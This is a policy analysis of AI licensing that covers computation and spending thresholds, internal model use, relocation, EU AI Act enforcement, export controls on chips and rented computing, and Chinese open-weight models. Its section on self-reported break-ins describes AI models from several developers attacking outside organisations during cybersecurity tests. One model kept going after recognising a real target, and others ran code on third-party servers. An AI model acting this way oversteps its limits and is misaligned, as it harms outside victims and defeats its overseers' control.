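FRONTIER adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates, but the July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. It is probably a drafting mistake, since such definitions usually cover both direct and indirect control, and Congress could correct it in a few words. An outside backer that pays for a laboratory's computation is a harder case. The laboratory might say that it had not "paid or incurred" the cost, and the backer might not control the laboratory, so it might not count as an affiliate.

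### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer can avoid needing a licence to release a model by keeping the model in-house. It loses the income from selling access, but it may still profit by using the model to write software, speed up its own research or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, trade on financial markets. As models become more useful inside a company, the company would lose less if it were refused a licence to release them.

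All developers keep models private while they test them, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public for longer, though not to avoid a rule. Private use can also hurt outsiders, as when an OpenAI research model that had not gone on sale broke into Hugging Face in July.

American proposals increasingly cover internal use. FRONTIER would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and its emergency orders could stop that use. Under the SAFE AI draft, testing would also come before internal use. European law has a wider gap, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The scope of its incident-reporting duty is also unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving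 RubyGems, a public library of software.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Several of these routes work because the threshold applies to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply it to the company instead. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator would then look at everything the company did, including how it used small models and models it had not released.

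Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Similarly, an AI developer whose models all stay under 10²⁶ operations might still let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

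With a company threshold, regulators would also not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, whatever it called its products. A high spending threshold would exclude start-ups, and the list of companies above it would change more slowly than the list of leading models.

This seems right for the routes that involve a large developer. A company that spends billions on AI cannot avoid licensing by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations or by shifting computation from training to answering queries. It could cut its research spending below $1 billion, but then it would probably fall out of the leading group.

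Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that their approach would cover too little. If dangerous abilities spread, a small company well behind the frontier could release a model that helped people make biological weapons, and a spending threshold would not apply to that company. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which would be useful wherever a dangerous model came from.

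This problem is no longer hypothetical for hacking, since anyone can download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But a high computation threshold has the same weakness. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. The objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to one of $1 billion.

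Lower thresholds would catch more developers. A bill in Michigan would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computation if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. That model reportedly cost $6 million, but the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more, and counting a year's spending is a sensible way to include them. The EU's power to designate individual models is even more flexible, but the AI Office would have to notice a dangerous model first, and by then its weights might already be online.

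### Moving abroad

A developer could also leave the country, but it would have to give up the market as well to escape most of these laws. Opponents of regulation raise this threat most often. FRONTIER applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model, so OpenAI would still be covered if it moved to Singapore and kept its American customers. The EU's Act likewise applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

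Meta has partly withdrawn from the EU market. Its licence for Llama 4, an open-weight family released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU to use the models. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation when it held back models that could process images, in a dispute that was largely about privacy law. But Meta was giving these models away, while OpenAI or Anthropic would lose paying customers if they excluded EU companies.

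Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large data centres to leave behind. Press reports linked the move to American restrictions on chips and on investment in Chinese AI, not to safety rules. The move is therefore better evidence that developers relocate to get chips and capital than that they relocate to avoid licences.

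Customers are probably the strongest tie to a country for a company that sells access to its models, because a licensing law can cover sales to them wherever the company is based. Chips tie developers to a country less directly. A large data centre takes years to build and needs a great deal of electricity, but a company can move its headquarters and keep renting computation where it did before. The United States also controls exports of the most advanced chips, so a developer that wanted to build elsewhere might need its permission to equip the new site.

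Staff and investors are more mobile. Researchers can refuse to emigrate, but they can also resign and start a laboratory elsewhere with investors' money. According to CSIS, only a handful of companies have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability that frontier development requires. Those companies would risk much of what makes them leaders if they left the United States, so only a very burdensome licence would make leaving worthwhile.

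These ties are much weaker for a laboratory that sells nothing, or that publishes its weights and has no customers to lose. They do not apply to developers already abroad. A strict American licence would therefore be more likely to influence where founders set up new laboratories than to drive out OpenAI or Anthropic.

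## Why the most visible companies carry most of the burden

Two developers can pose the same risk and have the same legal duties, yet one may face far more penalties because it is easier for the authorities to find or reports its own failures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies reported to face formal investigation under the EU's AI Act, and both had published accounts of break-ins by their own models. But they also have some of the most capable models, so a regulator who cared only about risk might have started with them too.

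### Complying or risking the penalty

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if:

C < p × F

C is the cost of complying, F is the penalty for not complying, and p is the probability that the authorities detect the violation and collect the penalty.

Suppose complying costs $30 million and the penalty for not complying is $100 million. A famous company with a 90% chance of being penalized expects to lose $90 million by ignoring the rule, so it complies. An obscure company with a 5% chance expects to lose only $5 million, so it doesn't. The rule makes only the famous company safer, and it gives the obscure one an expected cost advantage of $25 million, which could help it win customers.

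Raising the penalty to $500 million doesn't change the outcome, because the obscure company still expects to lose only $25 million. The penalty would have to exceed $600 million, which many small companies could never pay. A company with assets of $40 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $2 million however large the fine is. Better detection would work at the original penalty if it raised p above 0.3.

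Penalties also often rise with a company's size. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is reasonable, since a fine that would ruin a start-up would hardly affect Google, but a famous company therefore often faces both a higher p and a higher F.

Few frontier developers are obscure, however. Z.ai is well known in the industry, but an American regulator would struggle to collect a fine from it. In AI, p is more likely to be low because a developer has no assets within the regulator's reach, or because the violation happened inside the company and nobody outside knows about it.

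### Developers that reported their own models' break-ins

When an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Anthropic's disclosure was much more voluntary. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

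Meta and Google had similar incidents. For all three companies, the break-ins happened during tests involving Irregular, an outside contractor. Willison (2026), a programmer who has collected reports of such incidents, notes that Google knew about its incidents in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September.

| Developer | Break-in | How the public learned of the developer's role | Reported official response |
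|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's statement on 21 July, after Hugging Face announced the attack | EU information request; formal investigation expected |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's own review, published on 30 July | EU information request; formal investigation expected |
| Meta | One company | Meta's confirmation on 5 August of a press report | US senator's letter; not named in reports of the expected EU investigations |
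| Google | Three companies, May | Google's confirmation on 18 September, after a newspaper asked | Not named in reports of the expected EU investigations |

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but the European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

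Google is the most useful comparison for Anthropic. Each company's models broke into three organisations during tests that involved the same contractor, but Anthropic searched for its incidents and published them, while Google kept quiet for about two months. On those facts alone, Anthropic seems to have been treated worse despite being more open.

Some incidents were more serious than others, though. One Claude model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Google says its model stopped each intrusion once it determined that it was in a real company's systems. OpenAI's agents went further, running their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face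 breach* (2026). A regulator who ranked the incidents by severity could also have started with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Severity explains Meta's absence less well. Its model altered the internal systems of the company it broke into, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). But Meta and Google may have received unreported requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models, but she did not name them. Either visibility or risk could therefore explain which companies the EU contacted, and both probably played a part.

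Meta still attracted attention quickly. Two days after it confirmed the break-in, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to express "serious concern" about the company's safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

### When it pays to say nothing

A developer that discovers a failure has to weigh the consequences of reporting it. Suppose the penalty is $100 million and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the failure on their own. Staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million, while reporting costs the full $100 million. A company that cares only about money would report the failure if doing so cut the penalty below $10 million, which is the purpose of a safe harbour. In theory, raising the penalty for concealment above $1 billion would have the same effect.

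A 10% chance of discovery may be too low an estimate for a large developer. Google's incidents became public within about two months of the company learning of them, and contractors, employees and victims can talk to journalists. Disclosure can also help a company by letting it give its own account first. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI.

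A developer could also avoid finding anything to report by not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same temptation in rules triggered by a developer's own tests. Anthropic searched its test runs voluntarily, and if it hadn't, it would have had nothing to report.

European law may make this problem worse. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the AI Act's exemption for testing probably left OpenAI with no duty to report the attack. But according to Stanciuc, people familiar with the EU's inquiry believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If both are right, a developer could be fined for what it revealed in a report it had no duty to make.

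### Signing the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

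Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign the code. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects developers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. When the code came out, the Commission said that developers who did not sign could expect more requests for information, because it would know less about how they were complying. In principle, signing should therefore reduce a company's burden.

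The AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, partly fit that principle. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said some developers received no request about security because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, chosen because they had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

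In this case, the companies that stayed silent attracted the scrutiny, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. It is hard for outsiders to verify that a developer's model broke out of a test. When a regulator depends on companies to reveal their own violations, enforcement is more likely to punish the companies that disclose them.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and may now face the first formal investigations, while Meta refused to sign and is not mentioned in the reports. This suggests that signing offers little protection after a serious incident, though not that signing was a mistake, since the investigations would concern the break-ins.

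### India's permission requirement for large platforms

India briefly tried something closer to a licence. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still in testing. A general election was weeks away, and Google's chatbot, Gemini, had recently angered ministers with its answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

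Start-ups and investors objected. A junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

Visibility clearly mattered, since the advisory followed an embarrassing answer from a famous company's product. A start-up's model can be just as unreliable as Google's, but election misinformation does more damage if millions of people see it. Exempting start-ups was therefore defensible for that harm. It would be harder to defend for help with a biological weapon, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

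### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licensed stations

A licence can also make its holder easier to pressure about matters unrelated to the licence's purpose. In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night show on ABC, joked about how Donald Trump's supporters had reacted to the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, threatened broadcasters' licences and told ABC that it could settle the matter "the easy way or the hard way", according to Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control*.

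ABC does not need a licence to produce a talk show, but the stations that broadcast it do, and other companies own most of them. Two of the largest owners, Nexstar and Sinclair, dropped Jimmy Kimmel's show. Nexstar was seeking FCC approval for a $6.2 billion takeover at the time. ABC suspended Kimmel indefinitely but, after a public outcry, brought the show back within a week.

Only one station, WXUR in the Philadelphia area, ever lost its licence under the fairness doctrine, in 1973. But the threat can work even when the chance of losing a licence is tiny, because the loss would be so large. If losing its licences would cost a company $2 billion, a 2% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $40 million, which may be more than the cost of dropping a show for a while. Dean Burch, who chaired the FCC under President Nixon, called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". After visiting the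 networks on Nixon's behalf, the White House aide Charles Colson reported that "ABC will do anything we want."

Carr's threat had little to do with safety risk. A podcaster who made the same joke would have had no licence to lose. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concedes that nobody can tell how much of the suspension was due to the threat and how much was a commercial decision. Kimmel's fame helped bring the show back. In 1929 regulators warned two small left-wing stations, WEVD and WCFL, about their political programmes, and both toned them down.

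An AI licence could be abused in the same way. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could hint at trouble with the developer's next application, and the developer might change the answers without any formal order. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly the government can cut off a model, though the order cited security. Such a hint would put no pressure on an open-weight developer in China.

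### Why regulators may be right to focus on the leaders

Supporters of a narrow licence reply that the most visible developers also have the most capable models. The EU's extra duties for systemic-risk models follow this logic. These duties cover dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

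A regulator has few inspectors, so it makes sense to send them where they can reduce the most risk. Suppose five leading developers pose 16 units of risk each and 20 smaller ones pose 1 each. If an inspection halves a developer's risk, inspecting the five leaders removes 40 units, while inspecting five smaller developers removes only 2.5. The leaders may reasonably feel singled out, but inspecting them makes the public much safer than inspecting companies at random would.

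The reply depends on how much risk remains at each company. If the leading companies already have good safeguards, another inspection may achieve little. A less capable model with weak safeguards, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could then pose the greater hacking risk. A company's fame is a reasonable guide to where new abilities will appear first, but it is less useful for judging where an attacker can most easily use them.

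### How a licence can burden incumbents and protect them

Some opponents of licensing think it would mainly benefit the best-known companies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement, while legitimate competitors would have to stay out of the market. They describe lobbying for licensing as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. They also think having fewer developers is a safety risk, because when thousands of apps depend on one model, a single vulnerability can expose all of them.

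Tom Wheeler's Brookings article calls a licence a "golden ticket". In his experience, spectrum licences created near-monopolies, and their holders used the resulting wealth to gain political influence. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* objects that a start-up would have a reason to stay small, since it would avoid the cost of complying. This version of the objection is the most relevant to proposals like Altman's, which exempt small developers. Such a licence could discourage a successful start-up from growing into a serious rival, though it would not stop anyone from starting a company.

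These arguments and the complaint that licensing burdens the leaders can both be true. Suppose a licence costs every covered developer $30 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and half for one with sales of $60 million. The large company carries on, but the small one may give up. If it does, and it would otherwise have taken $100 million a year of the large company's profit, the licence leaves the large company $70 million a year better off.

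Now suppose the licence also delays the large company's models, and the company loses $100 million a year in profit to foreign and open-weight developers that need no licence. The company is then $30 million worse off overall. The licence still protects it from new American rivals, but not from the developers taking its customers.

The FCC's early limits on cable protected broadcasters, but the equal-time rule later put them at a disadvantage to YouTube. A company might therefore support a licence if its main rivals would need one too, but oppose it once unlicensed rivals became more important.

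Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is weak evidence of what a licence would do for OpenAI. The company may have wanted protection, feared the technology, or both. It may also have expected to help write the rules.

The two problems are difficult to solve together. Exempting small developers makes it easier for new competitors to enter, but it also leaves more developers uncovered. Applying the same terms to everyone treats well-known and obscure developers equally on paper, but the $30 million cost would drive out some small developers, and others would ignore the rule because they did not expect to be caught.

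## Extending a licence to foreign providers, model hosts and chip suppliers

A government that licenses its own AI developers can also set conditions for foreign developers that offer models in its market, companies that host those models, and chip suppliers. Such rules could cover most of the AI services that ordinary customers use. They have much less effect on models that people download and run themselves.

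An insurance company with 400 employees could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that can build working exploits, and run it on a server in its office to sort claims and look for flaws in its software. It would have no contract with the developer, Z.ai, and would use no outside host. The insurer is harmless, but a ransomware gang could run the model in the same way, and an official could not tell them apart from outside.

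### Market access in the European Union

A market-access rule binds everyone who sells into a territory, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act can also bind developers who sell nothing there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the EU market by first making it available there, whether through a paid service, a cloud company, an app or a download. Z.ai therefore took on duties in Europe when it let Europeans download GLM-5.3, even if it had no office or paying customer there.

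These duties fall short of a licence. A developer whose model reaches the computation threshold for the systemic-risk class must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Its other duties depend on the model and how the developer releases it.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
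| Technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The representative is a person or company in the EU that keeps the model's documents and answers the AI Office's questions. Developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk class don't need one, which spares small research projects the expense. The exemption also leaves the AI Office without a local contact for some of the developers it would find hardest to reach.

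The exemption applies only if the licence allows unrestricted use, modification and distribution and the developer does not monetise the model, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). That clause would probably disqualify Moonshot from the exemption, so the company would need a European representative however capable Kimi K3 is.

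Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them and impose fines. Developers whose models were available before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers work best on companies with European income. A developer that earns €2 million a year in Europe would rather leave than pay a €15 million fine. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of any developer by 4 December, so nobody knows whether a Chinese laboratory with no European assets would pay a fine.

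If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU, its duties can pass to whoever brings the model in. According to Freshfields, another law firm, a business that builds such a model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. An insurer in Lyon that only used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would not normally count as its provider. But the Commission's definition also covers internal use that affects people's rights, and using the model to sort insurance claims may well affect them. If Z.ai had excluded the EU, the insurer might have to give the AI Office documents about the model's training that only Z.ai has.

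Ordinarily, the AI Office would deal with Z.ai and leave the insurer's copy alone. Even if Z.ai obeyed an order to withdraw GLM-5.3, the copy on the server in Lyon would keep running. Market-access rules can also leave customers without models, as when Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU.

### Hosts, app stores and download sites

Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3, so most of its users need a host. A licence for hosts could require them to serve only models that have passed the government's tests, to screen requests for help with attacks, and to close the accounts of customers who repeatedly ask for such help. This would restore much of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, because the host handles every request.

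Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Its publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, also thinks that cloud services, identity systems and monitoring matter more than denying chips to rivals. The centre's emphasis on hosts is notable because it is generally sceptical of regulation and wants the government to drop export controls that don't work.

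Over the summer the Trump administration was reportedly considering a blunter measure, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma also reports talk of sanctions and of adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. By mid-October the department had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons. The listing restricts what companies may supply to Z.ai but doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models.

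Blanket liability would probably lead American hosts to drop Chinese models, even for harmless work. Some of their customers would then move to hosts in other countries, where American officials could not require screening. A duty to screen would keep more of those customers with hosts that the regulator can inspect.

Regulators can restrict phone users' access to a model more quickly through app stores. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek's app suspended from the local app stores while it examined how the company handled personal data. New users could not install the app for about two months, but people who already had it could keep using it, and DeepSeek's website still worked. The suspension also did not affect DeepSeek's published weights.

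Rules for sites that distribute weights would come closest to reaching the insurer, but Sharma, a law professor, writes that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful in the United States. One likely reason is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which stops the president from using emergency sanctions powers against the import of "informational materials". No court has decided whether model weights count. Even a lawful ban would have to cover every site with a copy, since a user who could not get GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face could look for it on a Chinese site.

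A ransomware gang without its own server could avoid a licensed host by renting bare chips and installing GLM-5.3 itself. Renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so eight would cost about $58 an hour. The rental company could check who the customer was, but would not necessarily know which model the customer was running.

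### Licences for chips and rented computing

Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else had bought and installed in another country, such as Malaysia.

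The department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
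- Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.
- The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, anywhere in the world.
- Data centres that already supply this much to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

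Twelve million units is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. DeepSeek reports that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 760 chips could do the same work in about five months. The rule would therefore let a company train a good model by the standards of late 2024, but not keep up with the leading developers. It should also constrain training more than everyday service, because training a large model works much better on chips with fast connections to each other, while a company can answer customers' requests from several small, separate data centres.

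To obey the rule, data centres need to know who their customers are and who owns those customers. BIS had already required identity checks in a January 2026 rule. Companies applying to export certain chips had to show that the buyer would screen its remote users, and had to list those in China and seven other places.

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Suppose each new Moonshot model starts four months behind the frontier and falls further behind until the next one replaces it. Its latest model would then be seven months behind on average with six-month gaps, and ten months behind with 12-month gaps. Defenders would gain an average of three months, provided that no other open-weight developer released something better in the meantime.

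This was a forecast made a week after the rule took effect, when Moonshot still had some access. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already late, and one source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation. The new rule could delay it further, into 2027. But that week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, whose new design, Z.ai says, lets a model of 750 billion parameters match ones three or four times as large. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly notes that DeepSeek produced competitive models despite having less computing power.

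Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips can hinder the development of future models but does little to stop people using those already published. The insurer in the example isn't Chinese, and a server with eight H200 chips, enough to hold a compressed model of 750 billion parameters, has about 1% of the processing power at which the November rule starts to apply. To cover the insurer, a regulator would have to lower that threshold by about 99%, which would mean licensing ordinary office equipment.

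The November rule also formally abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The category had never covered published weights. The US government has thus tightened its control over computing while giving up one of its standing tools for controlling models.

Some of the costs fall on other countries. Asian data centres have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but chip prices also fall for other reasons.

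### Limits on what the government buys

A government can refuse to buy products that contain certain models, which avoids most jurisdictional problems. According to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. The defence act of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls this the first American statute to ban specific foreign AI products.

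In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China proposed going further. Their report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The report also recommends an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The committees want the list because anyone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into something else without disclosing where it came from.

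Of these designs, only this one could make the insurer remove GLM-5.3, if the insurer also processes claims for Medicare, the federal health programme. The insurer would have to declare the model, then either replace it or lose the contract. Officials could not easily check the server, but under the False Claims Act a contractor that lied might have to pay three times the government's losses. Some contractors would probably drop Chinese models from all their work, since running two systems is expensive. An insurer without federal business could ignore the rule unless its work counted as critical infrastructure.

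The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model is easier than replacing a radio mast, though the committees say it can take months. If the government is going to object to these models eventually, acting early would save money.

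The proposal would do little about dangerous uses, however, because ransomware gangs don't bid for federal contracts. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the Cursor coding tool, which were using Chinese models for jobs such as customer service, programming and stock-taking. The report also describes an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model, and forbidding those banks to use DeepSeek would not have stopped the attack.

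Excluding models by nationality also ignores what they can do. It would bar a weak Chinese model that only counts boxes in a warehouse but allow an untested American one. An earlier bill to keep AI from foreign adversaries out of federal agencies at least made exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek. If the aim is safety, it would be better to require contractors to use only tested models, from any country.

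### China's registration system and closed border

China already requires approval for some domestic AI services and restricts foreign ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The same rules let the authorities have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. China blocks ChatGPT, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services there.

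The barrier greatly reduces competition from foreign services that the licence doesn't cover. A Chinese chatbot company that waits months for approval doesn't lose most of its customers to ChatGPT in the meantime, because ordinary users can't easily reach ChatGPT, though determined ones can with a VPN. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese developers used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale.

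Downloaded models cross the border more easily. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. China's 2023 rules also exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an insurer in Shanghai could run a downloaded American model on its own server without registering it. The Chinese government has extensive powers over the internet, but it chose to regulate public services and leave private use mostly to other laws.

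China's concern with content partly explains that choice. Its official 2024 testing standard lists content that violates "core socialist values" first among its risks, and a model used inside one company spreads little of that content. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A democracy that wanted to keep out models capable of designing weapons would need different tests but much the same blocking equipment, which a later government could use against political content.

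### Border charges and agreements among states

Since January 2026, the EU has instead charged importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon dioxide released in making them. The charge is based on the carbon price that European factories pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. In the forecasts that Branger and Quirion pooled, such charges reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%.

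In AI, a regulator could require a host to pay for a foreign model to take the tests that a licensed developer's model must pass, with credit for equivalent tests done abroad. This would remove the cost advantage that the licence gives unlicensed developers, though some of them, such as Z.ai, would still be much cheaper. A charge is also the wrong instrument for severe risks, because no fee makes up for serving a model that helps someone build a weapon. The useful part of the analogy is equal treatment, which for AI means holding foreign models to the same tests as licensed ones.

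A border charge is also harder to apply to a model than to steel, which customs officers can weigh. The insurer paid nothing for GLM-5.3 and nothing physical crossed a border, so there is no importer to charge. A border charge also does nothing in third countries, so a licensed American developer would still compete in Brazil against Chinese companies that had no licence to pay for.

An agreement among states could cover those markets, and it could start with few members. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. If both had required developers to get permission before publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the insurer could not have downloaded it. Such a requirement would be more effective than anything a government could do after publication. But each country would have to trust the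 other's inspectors, and one laboratory in a third country could still undo much of the benefit by publishing a comparable model.

Even allies have found it hard to match each other's rules. In 2022, the United States made its chip-equipment companies withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories. As of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades but still let their companies service machines installed there, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Those companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work.

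The June 2026 order against Anthropic probably made such agreements harder, because businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The United States could offer those guarantees to countries that adopt the same tests. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a similar incentive by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

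China might restrict access to its best models even without a treaty. Sharma and the House committees both mention reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreigners' access. If it imposes them, foreign attackers would lose a source of new open weights, as would everyone else who relies on them.

### Research, competition, speech and surveillance

Researchers depend on being able to download, alter and share models without asking permission. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, objects that export controls on open models would force developers to identify everyone who downloads them, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse. This is a good argument against controlling individual downloads, but it has less force against a test before release, which happens once and leaves later users anonymous. Tech Policy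 Press takes roughly this position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A model that fails the test is a harder case, because researchers would lose access to it too.

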